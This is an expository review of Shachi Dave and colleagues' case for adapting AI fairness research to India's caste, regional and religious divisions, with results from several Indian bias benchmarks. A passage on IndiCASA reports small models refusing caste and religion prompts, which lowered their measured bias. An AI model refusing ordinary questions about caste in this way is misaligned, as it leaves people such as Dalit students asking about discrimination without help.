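# Shachi Dave's argument that Western AI fairness frameworks must be adapted to India

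## The argument and the Indian social divisions behind it

Fairness research in artificial intelligence (AI) studies whether AI systems treat some groups worse than others. Shachi Dave, a language-technology researcher at Google in Bengaluru, and several co-authors argue that this field developed around the social divisions of Western countries. In their view, its methods misreport bias in India, where caste, religion and region matter a great deal. They want researchers to rebuild those methods around Indian society instead of translating them, an approach they call re-contextualization.

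Dave studied machine translation at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked at a few American startups before joining Google. She then returned to India and was a founding member of Google's research team there. Her recent papers list her affiliation as Google DeepMind.

In Pham's *Meet the researcher creating more access with language* (2021), an interview for Google's blog, Dave spoke mostly about access. She had seen friends, relatives and strangers struggle with "technology that doesn't work for them in their language". Her example was a village shop owner in Telangana, in southern India, who is most at ease in Telugu and goes online for the first time by speaking to a phone. She also said that people produce most of the data from which AI systems learn, so the data tends to reflect their prejudices. "I look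 for systematic ways to remove these biases," she said, which takes constant awareness of differences in language, background and financial status. She did not mention caste or religion, and her criticism of Western methods appears in papers she wrote with others, not in this interview.

Two months after the interview, Dave and her colleagues presented a language model (a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text) for 16 Indian languages and English in Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues (2021), *MuRIL*. A year later, five Google researchers (Shaily Bhatt, Sunipa Dev, Partha Talukdar, Dave and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran) made the argument about fairness. They set it out with experiments in Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, where NLP stands for natural language processing, and more briefly in a position paper, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), *Cultural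 Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*. Dave has since worked on related problems, co-writing Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), *TALES*, on how AI-written stories misrepresent Indian identities, and Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026), *MINERVA-Cultural*, a test of video understanding with questions that local experts wrote in their own languages.

### How a bias test works, and where the tests came from

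A common bias test changes one word in a sentence and compares how positive a program rates each version. Dave and co-authors give the example "Gujarati people love food", about the people of Gujarat in western India. The tester replaces "Gujarati" with "Kashmiri" or "Andamanese". Because only the group's name changes, a lower score for one group across many such sentences means the program has learned to link that name with something bad.

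"Gujarati" here is an identity term, a word that names a social group. Other tests use a proxy, such as a surname, which signals membership without stating it. Still others use a stereotype pair, such as (Bihari, labourer), and check how readily a model associates the two.

All of these tests start from a prepared list, and a group missing from it cannot appear in the results, however badly the model treats that group. Dev, Goyal and colleagues, including Dave, report in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) that the lists come mainly from social science literature, earlier NLP research and paid annotators. The annotators can only accept or reject the associations researchers show them. An early choice of groups can therefore pass from one test to the next. In *GeniL* (2024), Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues still described caste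 as less studied than gender and age, though *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, lists several newer tests made for India.

Early fairness research focused mostly on race and gender. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, point out that these two divisions dominate American public debate. Much of the early research also dealt with software that American police used to predict crime and courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and with American decisions about housing, loans and education. US discrimination laws, including the Civil Rights Acts and the Fair Housing Act, already covered many of these areas. Researchers adopted legal terms such as "disparate treatment" (treating people differently because of their group) and "disparate impact" (a neutral-looking rule that hurts one group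 more). Attempts to express these laws in statistical terms date back to the late 1960s.

Another reason was practical. American researchers can use census data that links names to race and Social Security data that links names to gender, but Dave and co-authors found no large resource like this for Indian names.

### The study on which Dave and co-authors build

Sambasivan and colleagues, who also worked at Google, interviewed 36 experts with 10 to 30 years of experience in social justice or with marginalised communities. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law and public policy. The others came from science and technology studies, development economics, sociology and journalism. Twenty-four of the 36 were in India. The interviews lasted an hour each and covered discrimination, data, law, stereotypes and the proxies that reveal a person's group. The team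 also analysed Indian news coverage, policy documents and AI deployments, starting from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme.

Dave and colleagues argue that fairness research is Western in the groups it studies, its legal concepts and its philosophy. They connect the field's idea of fairness with egalitarianism, consequentialism (judging actions by their results) and John Rawls's theory of how a society should distribute its goods. They contrast this with the anti-caste movement of B. R. Ambedkar, which had its own idea of social justice. They also found that only a handful of the 138 papers published in 2019 and 2020 by FAccT, the field's leading conference, mentioned a non-Western country. One of them, on predictive policing in New Delhi, engaged with such a setting in any depth.

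The count is hard to dispute for those two years. The interviews are weaker evidence. The team chose respondents for their expertise and found them by direct approach and through personal contacts. The interviews produced a well-informed list of the ways AI can harm Indian communities, but they did not measure how often it does. The two studies are also not independent. Prabhakaran is an author of both, and Dave and co-authors took their list of social divisions from the earlier paper, so agreement between the two lists is not further confirmation.

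The word "Western" is also somewhat loose. Dave and co-authors define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia, together with their shared norms, beliefs and political systems, but the legal history above and the name lists are American. A German or French researcher could reasonably object that the Fair Housing Act is as foreign to their country as it is to India. The philosophical part of the argument fits the wider definition better.

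### Four premises and a conclusion

In the position paper, Dave and co-authors arrange their case under three headings: societal context, gaps in technology, and values. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The groups that suffer disadvantage differ from one society to another.
2. Tests that rely on Western groups, names and stereotypes misreport bias in India.
3. Data and language technology serve Indian communities unequally.
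4. Every fairness fix carries values, and outsiders should not impose theirs.

Therefore researchers must adapt the whole process to India, from collecting the data to deciding what counts as fair.

The third premise concerns people whose exclusion better word lists would not fix. If only the first two premises were true, researchers might be able to keep the Western method and put Indian names and castes in its word lists. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, half of India's population had no internet access, and this half consisted mainly of women, rural communities and Adivasis, the indigenous tribes of South Asia. People who write little online leave little text for training or testing a model. A model may also work badly in their language, which disadvantages them even if it has learned no stereotype about them.

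The fourth premise is a moral claim, so experiments on models cannot establish it. Anyone who corrects a model must decide "how fair is fair enough", as Dave and co-authors put it, and they believe researchers usually answer from unstated Western assumptions. An imported fix might ignore India's reservations, for instance, which are constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects this one would still have good reason to build Indian tests and collect Indian data, but no reason to change the standard of fairness itself. Sambasivan and colleagues are more demanding, and warn that adjusting models to India can be "window dressing" if nothing else changes.

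### Caste, region and religion

Dave and co-authors use the term "axis of disparity" for a social division along which people are advantaged or disadvantaged. They treat two axes, caste and region, as specific to India.

Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit and traditionally marry within. The traditional scheme has four broad classes (from highest to lowest, Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra), and there are thousands of individual castes. Dalits, the communities once treated as "untouchable", fall outside and below the four classes. Indian law uses other categories: Scheduled Castes, which covers most Dalits; Scheduled Tribes, for Adivasis; and Other Backward Classes, for many other disadvantaged communities. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits at 17% of the population, Adivasis at 8% and Other Backward Classes at 40%. A surname, occupation or neighbourhood can reveal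 a person's caste. The lower castes still have less schooling, more poverty and poorer access to technology, and Dave and co-authors add that language data often leaves them out.

Dave and co-authors use "region" to mean the ethnicity associated with a part of the country. Most Indian states have a dominant group with its own language and customs, such as the Haryanvis of Haryana. Stereotypes about these groups are old and well documented. In a 1977 survey by Thomas de Souza, students in Mumbai described Punjabis as brave and Kannadigas, the people of Karnataka, as cunning. They gave unfavourable traits to South Indians more often.

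The remaining four axes are religion, gender, disability, and gender identity and sexual orientation. They exist everywhere but take a local form in India. About 80% of Indians are Hindu and 14% are Muslim, and most of the rest are Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains and followers of indigenous faiths. Dave and co-authors cite figures showing that 21% of women are in the labour force, compared with 76% of men. An American list of typically female jobs is unlikely to fit such a labour market. The gender identity axis includes the hijra community, intersex and transgender people whom Indian society has long treated as outcasts.

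The Indian and global axes overlap. Dave and co-authors note that region appears in other countries too, for example as nationality. Caste also persists among people who emigrate. A legal researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues that "Silicon Valley Brahmins" do not question the social structure they grew up in, and that their white colleagues do not understand caste well enough to notice the harm. If so, a test for caste bias would also be useful in California.

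### Hard cases for the first premise

Religion is an axis of bias in both India and the West, but the groups hold different positions on it. Christians are a majority in much of the West but only 2.3% of India's population. A test that takes Christians as the baseline and measures how much worse a model treats everyone else would make little sense in a country that is four-fifths Hindu, and a Western list of religious groups may well omit Jains (0.4%). A Western test for anti-Muslim bias would still be relevant, because Muslims face prejudice in India too, and Sambasivan and colleagues list lynchings and online Islamophobia among the harms. Testers also can't identify disadvantaged groups by size alone, since Other Backward Classes are a disadvantaged category and make up two-fifths of the country.

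Race also divides people in India, although a quick reading of the argument suggests that race is a Western concern and caste the Indian one. People from India's North-East, about 4% of the population, face racist slurs, discrimination and physical attacks, often because of their facial features. Sambasivan and colleagues treat ethnicity as a separate axis for this discrimination, while Dave and co-authors classify it under region. In the 2023 survey by Dev and colleagues, which asked university students in other parts of India to write down stereotypes they knew, six respondents linked "north eastern" with "chinese". This stereotype is about looks and foreignness, which makes it much closer to what Americans mean by race than to rivalry between states. A test that only swaps the names of states could detect hostility to the word "Mizo" (a people of the North-East) but miss a facial recognition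 system that works badly on Mizo faces. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form, which is that societies share several axes, including race, but differ in which groups fall on each axis and how people recognise them.

The two papers disagree about whether class should count as an axis. Sambasivan and colleagues include it. They report that 30% of Indians live below the poverty line, and they name literacy, mother tongue and phone type as proxies for class. They say models in India favour middle-class users. Dave and co-authors leave class out, explaining in a footnote that they see it as an attribute that cuts across several axes rather than an immutable characteristic.

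Neither half of that reason is convincing. Gender also cuts across caste, religion and region, yet it stays on the list. People can change their religion, and many become disabled during their lives. A better, practical defence, which the paper does not spell out, is that tests of caste and region pick up a good deal of class prejudice without a separate axis, because class usually appears as the attribute in a stereotype pair. Respondents in the survey by Dev and colleagues wrote that a Scheduled Caste person is "poor", and the pair (Bihari, labourer) similarly links a region to a class. But these tests would miss a model that serves poor people badly whatever their caste, for example because it handles their way of speaking poorly. Dave had named financial status in the 2021 interview as something developers must keep in mind, and Dev and colleagues, including Dave, later listed socioeconomic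 status alongside caste and gender among India's disparities.

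## Testing language models for caste, religious and regional bias

The second premise is that tests built on Western groups, names and stereotypes mismeasure bias in India. Supporting it requires showing that language models are biased about Indian groups, and that Western tests miss this bias or measure it wrongly. The experiments by Dave and co-authors mostly address the first point, using the usual methods with Indian words.

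### The word-swap test

In 2022 Bhatt and colleagues, including Dave, applied the word-swap test to a widely used program that rates how positive a sentence is. They collected sentences containing an identity term from English-language Indian news and magazine articles: 357 for region, 1,050 for caste and 1,200 for religion. They aimed for the same number of sentences per term, so that the topics usually linked with one group would not skew the result. Then they replaced each term with the others on the same axis and recorded how much the rating changed.

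"Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes) lowered the rating. Among regional terms, "Mizoram" and "Telangana" lowered it, while "Rajasthan" and "Gujarat" raised it, though each regional term was tested in at most ten sentences. Among religious terms, "Muslim" and "Hindu" both lowered the rating, and "Jain" and "Christian" raised it.

Hindus are India's majority, so a low score for "Hindu" can hardly reflect prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. The score shows only that the program links the word with negative language. "Hindu" and "Muslim" may often appear together in reports of religious violence, for example, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The same doubt applies to "Dalit". Bhatt and colleagues cite research showing that Indian newspapers focus on prejudice, violence and conflict when they cover lower castes. Articles that condemn attacks on Dalits could therefore lower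 the score as much as articles that insult them. A low score can still do harm, because a company that sorts comments with this program would mark down a harmless sentence for containing "Dalit". But readers must already know which groups are disadvantaged, because the score alone does not show it.

The program's scores also changed with features of Indian English. Bhatt and colleagues tested 266 sentences with features of the dialect, each matched with a version that lacked the feature. The features did not consistently raise or lower the score. "I was there yesterday only" scored lower than its match, but "my father, he works for a solar company" scored higher. Because the test compared Indian English with Western English, it does not show how the program treats speakers from different Indian groups.

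### Stereotype pairs from six annotators

Bhatt and colleagues also built a list of stereotype pairs for region and religion. They combined each identity term with words for jobs, school subjects, behaviour, food, clothing and social status. This produced far too many pairs, so they kept only pairs whose words appeared together in a sentence in the news collection. They also dropped words that appeared with every group on an axis. That left 2,556 region pairs and 1,296 religion pairs.

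Six annotators judged whether pairs were stereotypes "widely held by the society". Two came from the North-East, two from central India, one from the west and one from the south. Three annotators judged every pair, and three more judged those that at least two of the first three had called stereotypical. Three or more annotators called 15 region pairs and 52 religion pairs stereotypes. All six did so for (Tamilian, mathematician), and three did for (Muslim, terrorist).

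The small totals are to be expected, since combining word lists is bound to produce mostly nonsense. The second round is more worrying because 71 of the 86 region pairs that received at least two votes finished with exactly two, so none of the three extra annotators confirmed them. The same happened to 177 of 229 religion pairs. Stereotypes may well vary across India, but six people are too few to tell a local stereotype from a personal impression.

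The votes were still informative. The terms in pairs with more votes generally appeared together more often in Wikipedia. Language models were also more likely to produce these pairs when filling in the blank in a sentence about what members of a group "are most likely to work as".

The team also tried to collect pairs for caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable. The team suggested that the annotators may not have known enough about these marginalised groups and their lives. This left a large gap, because caste is central to the argument. The team's 2022 evidence of caste bias in models came from swapping seven broad terms.

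### The SPICE survey

Dev and colleagues responded in 2023 by asking people to write down stereotypes themselves. They surveyed students in Delhi, Haryana, Odisha, Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh at government-run and government-aided universities, where reservations bring in people from many castes. Each student listed between 5 and 15 stereotypes and was paid 1,000 rupees. The 655 valid responses produced a dataset, named SPICE, of more than 2,000 stereotypes, at least 121 of them about caste.

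The researchers then looked up the attributes' offensiveness ratings in an earlier dataset, which used a scale from -1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). Stereotypes about Brahmins averaged -0.74, and those about Dalits and Scheduled Castes averaged 2.33. Stereotypes about Hindus averaged -0.5 and those about Muslims 2.71, a contrast that the word-swap test had not detected. However, only 217 of roughly 1,400 attributes had ratings, and Indian slurs often had none.

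The team tested models with pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The model must classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Being Punjabi implies nothing about drinking, so the correct answer is neither. A model that classifies the second sentence as following from the first has treated "Punjabi" as a sign of alcoholism. The table shows how often four models made this kind of mistake.

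| Model | Region, earlier pairs only | Region, with SPICE pairs added | Caste | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 9.1% | 11.5% | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| RoBERTa | 6.2% | 10.7% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| XLNet | 7.5% | 16.0% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| ELECTRA | 8.4% | 14.0% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

The rise in the regional scores depends partly on which pairs the team added. Each score is an average over a list, so it goes up if the model gets the new pairs wrong more often than the earlier ones. The rise does show that the earlier lists missed associations present in these models. But those lists also covered Indian regional stereotypes, so the comparison cannot show that a Western test would have done worse.

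The caste scores have a different weakness, which is that they count associations based on a word's meaning the same as those based on prejudice. All four models linked "Dalit" with "untouchable" and "poor", which is clearly harmful. They also linked "Baniya" with "trader", which Dev and colleagues point out is the word's literal meaning. The links between "Brahmin" and "pujari" (a temple priest) and between "Kshatriya" and "warrior" are similar, since these are the traditional roles of the two classes. A comparison with randomly matched pairs would have helped to show how much of the score was due to prejudice.

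SPICE also fell short of its aim to include the people whom the 2022 study had missed. Only 6% of respondents identified as Scheduled Caste and 4% as Scheduled Tribe, against population shares of about 17% and 9%. Another 55% were in the General category, which covers people outside the disadvantaged groups. More than nine in ten were aged 18 to 24, and the survey had no site in the North-East. Respondents wrote the stereotypes in English, which Dev and colleagues acknowledge is often a mark of privilege in India. Even a common entry could come mostly from one place. Of the 18 students who wrote that Hindus are devotional, 17 were at the urban site in the south. These limits make SPICE poor evidence of how common particular stereotypes are, though it is good evidence that they exist.

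### Caste and religion in newer models

The four models in the table date from 2019 and 2020. Today's chatbots are far more capable, and their developers train them to avoid offensive answers, so the old percentages are weak evidence of how current chatbots would score.

In *FairI Tales* (2025), Nawale, Khan and colleagues tested 14 newer models with a benchmark named INDIC-BIAS. It covers 85 groups: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. Sociologists helped select more than 1,800 topics, GPT-4o turned them into scenarios, and annotators checked the resulting 20,000 templates. In one task, a model reads two versions of a scenario, such as a Hindu man or a Muslim man being caught picking a tourist's pocket, and chooses the more plausible one. In another, it decides who was responsible for an ambiguous event. The researchers consider a refusal the best answer in both tasks.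 In a third task, the model writes a longer text, such as advice or a report.

In scenarios about crime, the models chose the Dalit version nearly 70% of the time and the Brahmin version less than 35%. For stereotypes about occupation, they matched Dalits with the expected stereotype in nearly 72% of cases and Brahmins in nearly 40%. Random answers would give 33%. Safety training made a large difference in some models. GPT-4o refused 90% of the negative caste scenarios in the plausibility task, but GPT-4o mini refused 0.6%.

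Religion again followed a different pattern from caste. Larger religions tended to do badly, while Buddhists, Jains and Sufis did well, much as in the 2022 word-swap test. Because the measure compares a group's rank in negative scenarios with its rank in positive ones, one group can gain only if another loses. A poor result for a large religion therefore does not show that the models' output is hostile to it.

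In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters' caste and religion with each state's population. With a basic prompt, the model overrepresented both Hindus and people from the General castes in every state. The General castes exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points in birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 points in those set in Odisha. When asked for "another" or "a different" story, the model sometimes underrepresented the General castes in Rajasthan and Odisha, but it usually still overrepresented them in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu.

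Most of the weddings may have been Hindu because a writer asked for a typical wedding would describe the most common kind. This does not explain the caste result, because the General castes are a minority of the population. The study tested only one model, but together with the word-swap test it shows that a group can dominate a model's stories while its name carries negative associations, a pattern that a single score for "religious bias" would hide.

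### Hints instead of labels

Many newer models avoid stereotypes when a question names a group. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions that only hint at one. For example, they wrote that "Person A" wears a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins, instead of calling Person A a Brahmin. They then told a short story about two people and asked a question such as which of them was the criminal. The correct reply was that the answer was unknown, because the story did not contain it.

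The researchers calculated a bias score as (1 − u) × (2p − 1), where u is the share of "unknown" answers and p is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no lean in either direction, and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer. A model that answers "unknown" in two cases out of ten, and picks the stereotype in seven of every eight remaining cases, scores 0.60.

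The eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) averaged exactly that on caste, the highest of the six axes. Socioeconomic status came next at 0.43, and religion scored 0.11. Two closed models had lower caste scores, 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the researchers replaced the hints with irrelevant details such as a blue pen, the open-weight models almost always answered correctly, so the hints caused the bias. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples cut the open-weight scores for gender, region, religion and socioeconomic status to 0.04 or less, but the caste score fell only to 0.23.

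The ranking of the axes is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The caste questions came from an Indian test and the others from an American one. Ten people in India checked the caste hints, while a worldwide pool of 100 checked the rest. "Region" in this test also includes groups such as Americans, so its low score can't be used to judge bias against Biharis or Mizos. The closed models answered a sample of only 600 questions across all axes. But the finding that caste bias is strong does not depend on the ranking. Some open-weight models had high scores even when the question named the caste, including Llama 3.1 8B (0.48) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.41).

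Less formal checks have also found caste bias in commercial chatbots. *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review's Italian edition, reported that caste prejudice pervades OpenAI's models. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), by the policy researcher David Sathuluri, describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. All three gave surnames from dominant castes to "the most intelligent engineer". Grok gave the surname Valmiki, which is historically tied to Dalit sanitation workers, to someone who cleans up human waste by hand. Sathuluri gives examples but no counts, so the audit cannot show how often this happens. When asked to polish a text that introduced "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". Tests that look for offensive associations would miss this problem.

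### Advice about pay

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 39,150 prompts that imitate Indian technology workers asking what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what price to charge. Each prompt states one of 87 facts about a person's identity. When only that fact changed, the recommended figures differed by 20.2% on average across nine models. The average gap was 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0% for GPT-5.4 and 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model.

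The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so erratic answers raise it just as prejudice does, and it does not show that Dalits receive advice worth 20% less. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently the groups ranked in the same order, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.344, in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The consistency was weak, though greater than chance would produce. Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps and one of the least consistent orders, which suggests that much of its gap came from unstable answers. The models were all available by May 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

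For most of the models, the largest gaps were between urban and rural people, with disability typically among the next largest. Dave and co-authors did not include an urban-rural axis among their six. A later open testing framework, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), covers 13 categories, including urban-rural identity, tribal community and socioeconomic status.

### Translated tests

The most direct evidence that Western tests can mislead comes from *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026), which used machine translation to put 362 English test items, most of them from the established tests StereoSet and BBQ, into Hindi and six other languages. It then measured whether ten open models assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped or the counter-stereotyped version of each item. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, so a tester could easily conclude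 that the models were less biased in Hindi.

Kumar checked this by comparing the scores item by item. When he reworded an item in English, its old and new scores correlated at 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). When he translated it into another language, the correlation was only 0.23. Individual scores were as far from neutral as before, but they leaned in different directions, so they cancelled out in the average. Rewording an item within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84, so the Hindi scores were not just random. The lower average could mean less bias or a different pattern of bias, and this test can't be used to determine which. Kumar used fairly small models, and most of the drop came from the StereoSet items. The finding still supports Dave and co-authors' warning against translating existing tests, although it applies to Korean and Swahili as much as to Hindi.

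The results of tests written in India can also depend on the language used. *AmchiBias* (2026) compares stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences about groups in Goa, in English and in Konkani, the local language. Five models preferred the caste stereotype in 53.5% to 67.3% of the English pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. In Konkani, the rate fell to between 43.6% and 51.5% for three of the models. One possible reason is that Konkani speakers use their own caste names, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, while the models' training text mostly uses the names common across India. If so, a test based on a nationwide list of caste terms could mismeasure bias in Goa, much as a test based on a Western list mismeasures it in India.

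## Whether Indian data and Indian models reduce the problem

The third premise is that data and language technology serve Indian communities unequally. Bhatt and colleagues worry about communities that write little online and about those whose writing developers discard, since filters meant to remove low-quality text can also remove dialect. They expect such filters to do more damage in India, where there is already little text by marginalised groups. They recommend collecting language data directly from these groups.

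Model performance also varies between languages. In the video test by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of seven models, scored 48% in Indian English, 42% in Hindi, 39% in Marathi, 32% in Tamil and 28% in Telugu. People scored between 93% and 98% in all five. Each language had its own videos and questions, so harder questions in some languages may explain part of the gap. A shortage of text can't be the only cause, since the same model scored 36% in Russian, which the researchers class as a relatively high-resource language.

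Collecting more Indian data and building Indian models could improve a model's knowledge of a group without improving how it represents the group, or improve both without reducing its bias. A model has knowledge of a group if it answers questions about the group correctly. It represents the group well if the stories and advice it writes fit the way members of the group live. It is unbiased if it does not treat them worse than others or make negative assumptions about them. A model might correctly answer that people in Odisha do not usually serve pakhala, a fermented rice dish, at weddings, and still include it in a wedding story. It might also write a wedding story with the right food but show bias against Dalits by making the thief a Dalit.

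### MuRIL and multilingual BERT

Bhatt and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is an older Google model that covers many languages. MuRIL, which Dave helped to build, was trained on more Indian data. It does much better than mBERT on standard tasks in Indian languages, with a 20% improvement in recognising names in text.

The team used a measure called DisCo, which counts how many of a model's word predictions depend on the gender of a name. The tester takes a sentence with a blank, such as "Pooja likes to ...", and tries it with many women's and men's names. A statistical test then picks out the words that the model predicts significantly more often for one gender. If the test picks out only "cook" for women's names and "drive" for men's names, the sentence scores 2. The DisCo score is the average over all the sentences.

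MuRIL looked less biased than mBERT when tested with 300 American names, such as Mary and John, but more biased when tested with 300 Indian names, such as Pooja and Rahul. A company that used the American names to choose a model for Indian users would have chosen the wrong one. The comparison strongly supports the second premise because it uses Western and Indian versions of the same test.

mBERT probably scored lower because it had learned less about Indian names, and a model has to recognise Pooja as a woman's name before it can apply stereotypes about women to her. DisCo counts harmless associations as well as harmful ones. The team applied it only to gender, so the result does not show what either model associates with a Dalit surname.

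MuRIL also completed sentences with the team's 2022 stereotype pairs more often than mBERT did. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to MuRIL's Indian training data. Later results from *AmchiBias*, the test about groups in Goa, fit this explanation. In English, MuRIL preferred the stereotyped sentence in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for mBERT.

The comparison therefore supports the call for local tests but complicates the call for local data, because text from a society contains that society's prejudices. Indian data may still be worth having, since a model that can't recognise Pooja's name isn't much use to her. But developers who add it should expect to do more work on bias afterwards.

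### Neutral scores in Konkani

*AmchiBias* contains 313 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. It also includes a meaningless version of each item, used to test how often a model rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable than the meaningless one. A model that understands the language should score close to 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Stereotype preferred, English | Stereotype preferred, Konkani | Language check, Konkani |
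|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 91.4% |

All five models score as almost perfectly fair in Konkani, but the scores for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are meaningless because those two models could not distinguish Konkani sentences from nonsense.

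The other three models, which focus on Indian languages, handled Konkani much better, but the researchers conclude that they lack information about Goan society. In English, MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 had bias scores 16 and 20 percentage points lower for groups known only in Goa, such as the Tarvottis (seafarers), than for groups known across India, such as Catholics. MuRIL's training data also included only 46 Konkani documents.

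This conclusion is plausible but less certain than the one about language. MuRIL's Konkani average of 50.2% combines 69.7% for pairs about language groups with 34.5% for pairs about occupations, so opposite preferences partly cancelled out. A model with no associations should be near 50% on both. Whatever the cause, the average is not evidence of fairness. If developers add Goan text, the bias scores may well rise, and anyone who looks only at those scores would mistake better coverage of Goa for a setback.

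Refusals can also produce low bias scores. *IndiCASA* (2025), another Indian bias test, reports that Google's Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. The smallest of them, Gemma 3 1B, had the lowest overall bias score. Some other small models skipped many items because they did not follow the instructions reliably. Refusing is a good response to a question that invites prejudice, but a model that won't discuss caste can't help a Dalit student who asks about discrimination. Bhatt and colleagues had already warned against using their lists to prove that a model is unbiased.

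### Stories about Indian places

The most detailed evidence on representation comes from TALES, a study Dave co-wrote about AI-written stories. Bhagat and colleagues first asked 24 people at an Indian academic institution to read GPT-4 stories about life in their home regions. Nine discussed the stories in small groups and 15 marked them individually. The researchers sorted the complaints into seven types.

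| Type of misrepresentation | Example from a story |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls by the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken, which would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | Bengali floor art has the general name "rangoli" instead of "alpana" |
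| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "phuphaji", a word for an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is "Father Thomas" |

For the main study, the team hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indic languages. The prompts asked for stories about subjects like a visit to a local market or a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal wish. Each annotator read five stories about a place they knew well and marked whatever was wrong.

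They marked 2,925 misrepresentations, about one for every five sentences, and 88% of the stories had at least one. The 88% is hard to interpret alone because only one person judged each story, and that person was told to look for errors. There were also no stories by human writers for comparison, and an outsider writing about a small town in Odisha might make just as many errors.

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more misrepresentations than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with fewer digital resources, including Telugu, Marathi and Odia, had about four times as many as the English ones. Linguistic errors accounted for much of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the Hindi group and 0.4 in the nine languages with fewer resources. The researchers attribute this to those stories containing fewer cultural details. Counting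 only cultural inaccuracies would therefore make stories in languages such as Odia look better than the English ones.

The size of the town mattered less. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of a million or more. Cultural and factual errors rose most, perhaps because models have learned less about small places.

The next table compares the models. "Cultural items" are words for local foods, clothes, rituals, places and similar things. The last two columns show how many questions about Indian culture each model answered correctly.

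| Model | Errors per story | Cultural items per story | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 82.2% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 86.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 72.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 72.2% | 57.6% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 69.4% | 41.0% |

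Llama made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest cultural items and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. It probably included fewer items because its stories were shorter, since it used 2.1 per sentence, the same as Gemini and more than the other four models. Bhagat and colleagues suggest instead that its stories were generic. Llama also made more errors per sentence than Gemini, 0.2 compared with 0.1.

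GPT-4.1 used the annotators' corrections to turn each marked passage into a question, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands, and 61 people checked the results. The final set has 1,683 questions. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indic languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly answered 76% of the English questions about errors in its own stories, so many of those errors were about facts it could give correctly when asked.

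Bhagat and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge does not explain most of the errors, which may be a slight overstatement. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% of the Indic ones, so lucky guesses raised the English score more. A direct question also makes clear which detail matters, whereas a story does not. The two models with the most correct answers made the fewest errors per story, and the one with the fewest correct answers made the most errors, which suggests that knowledge helps.

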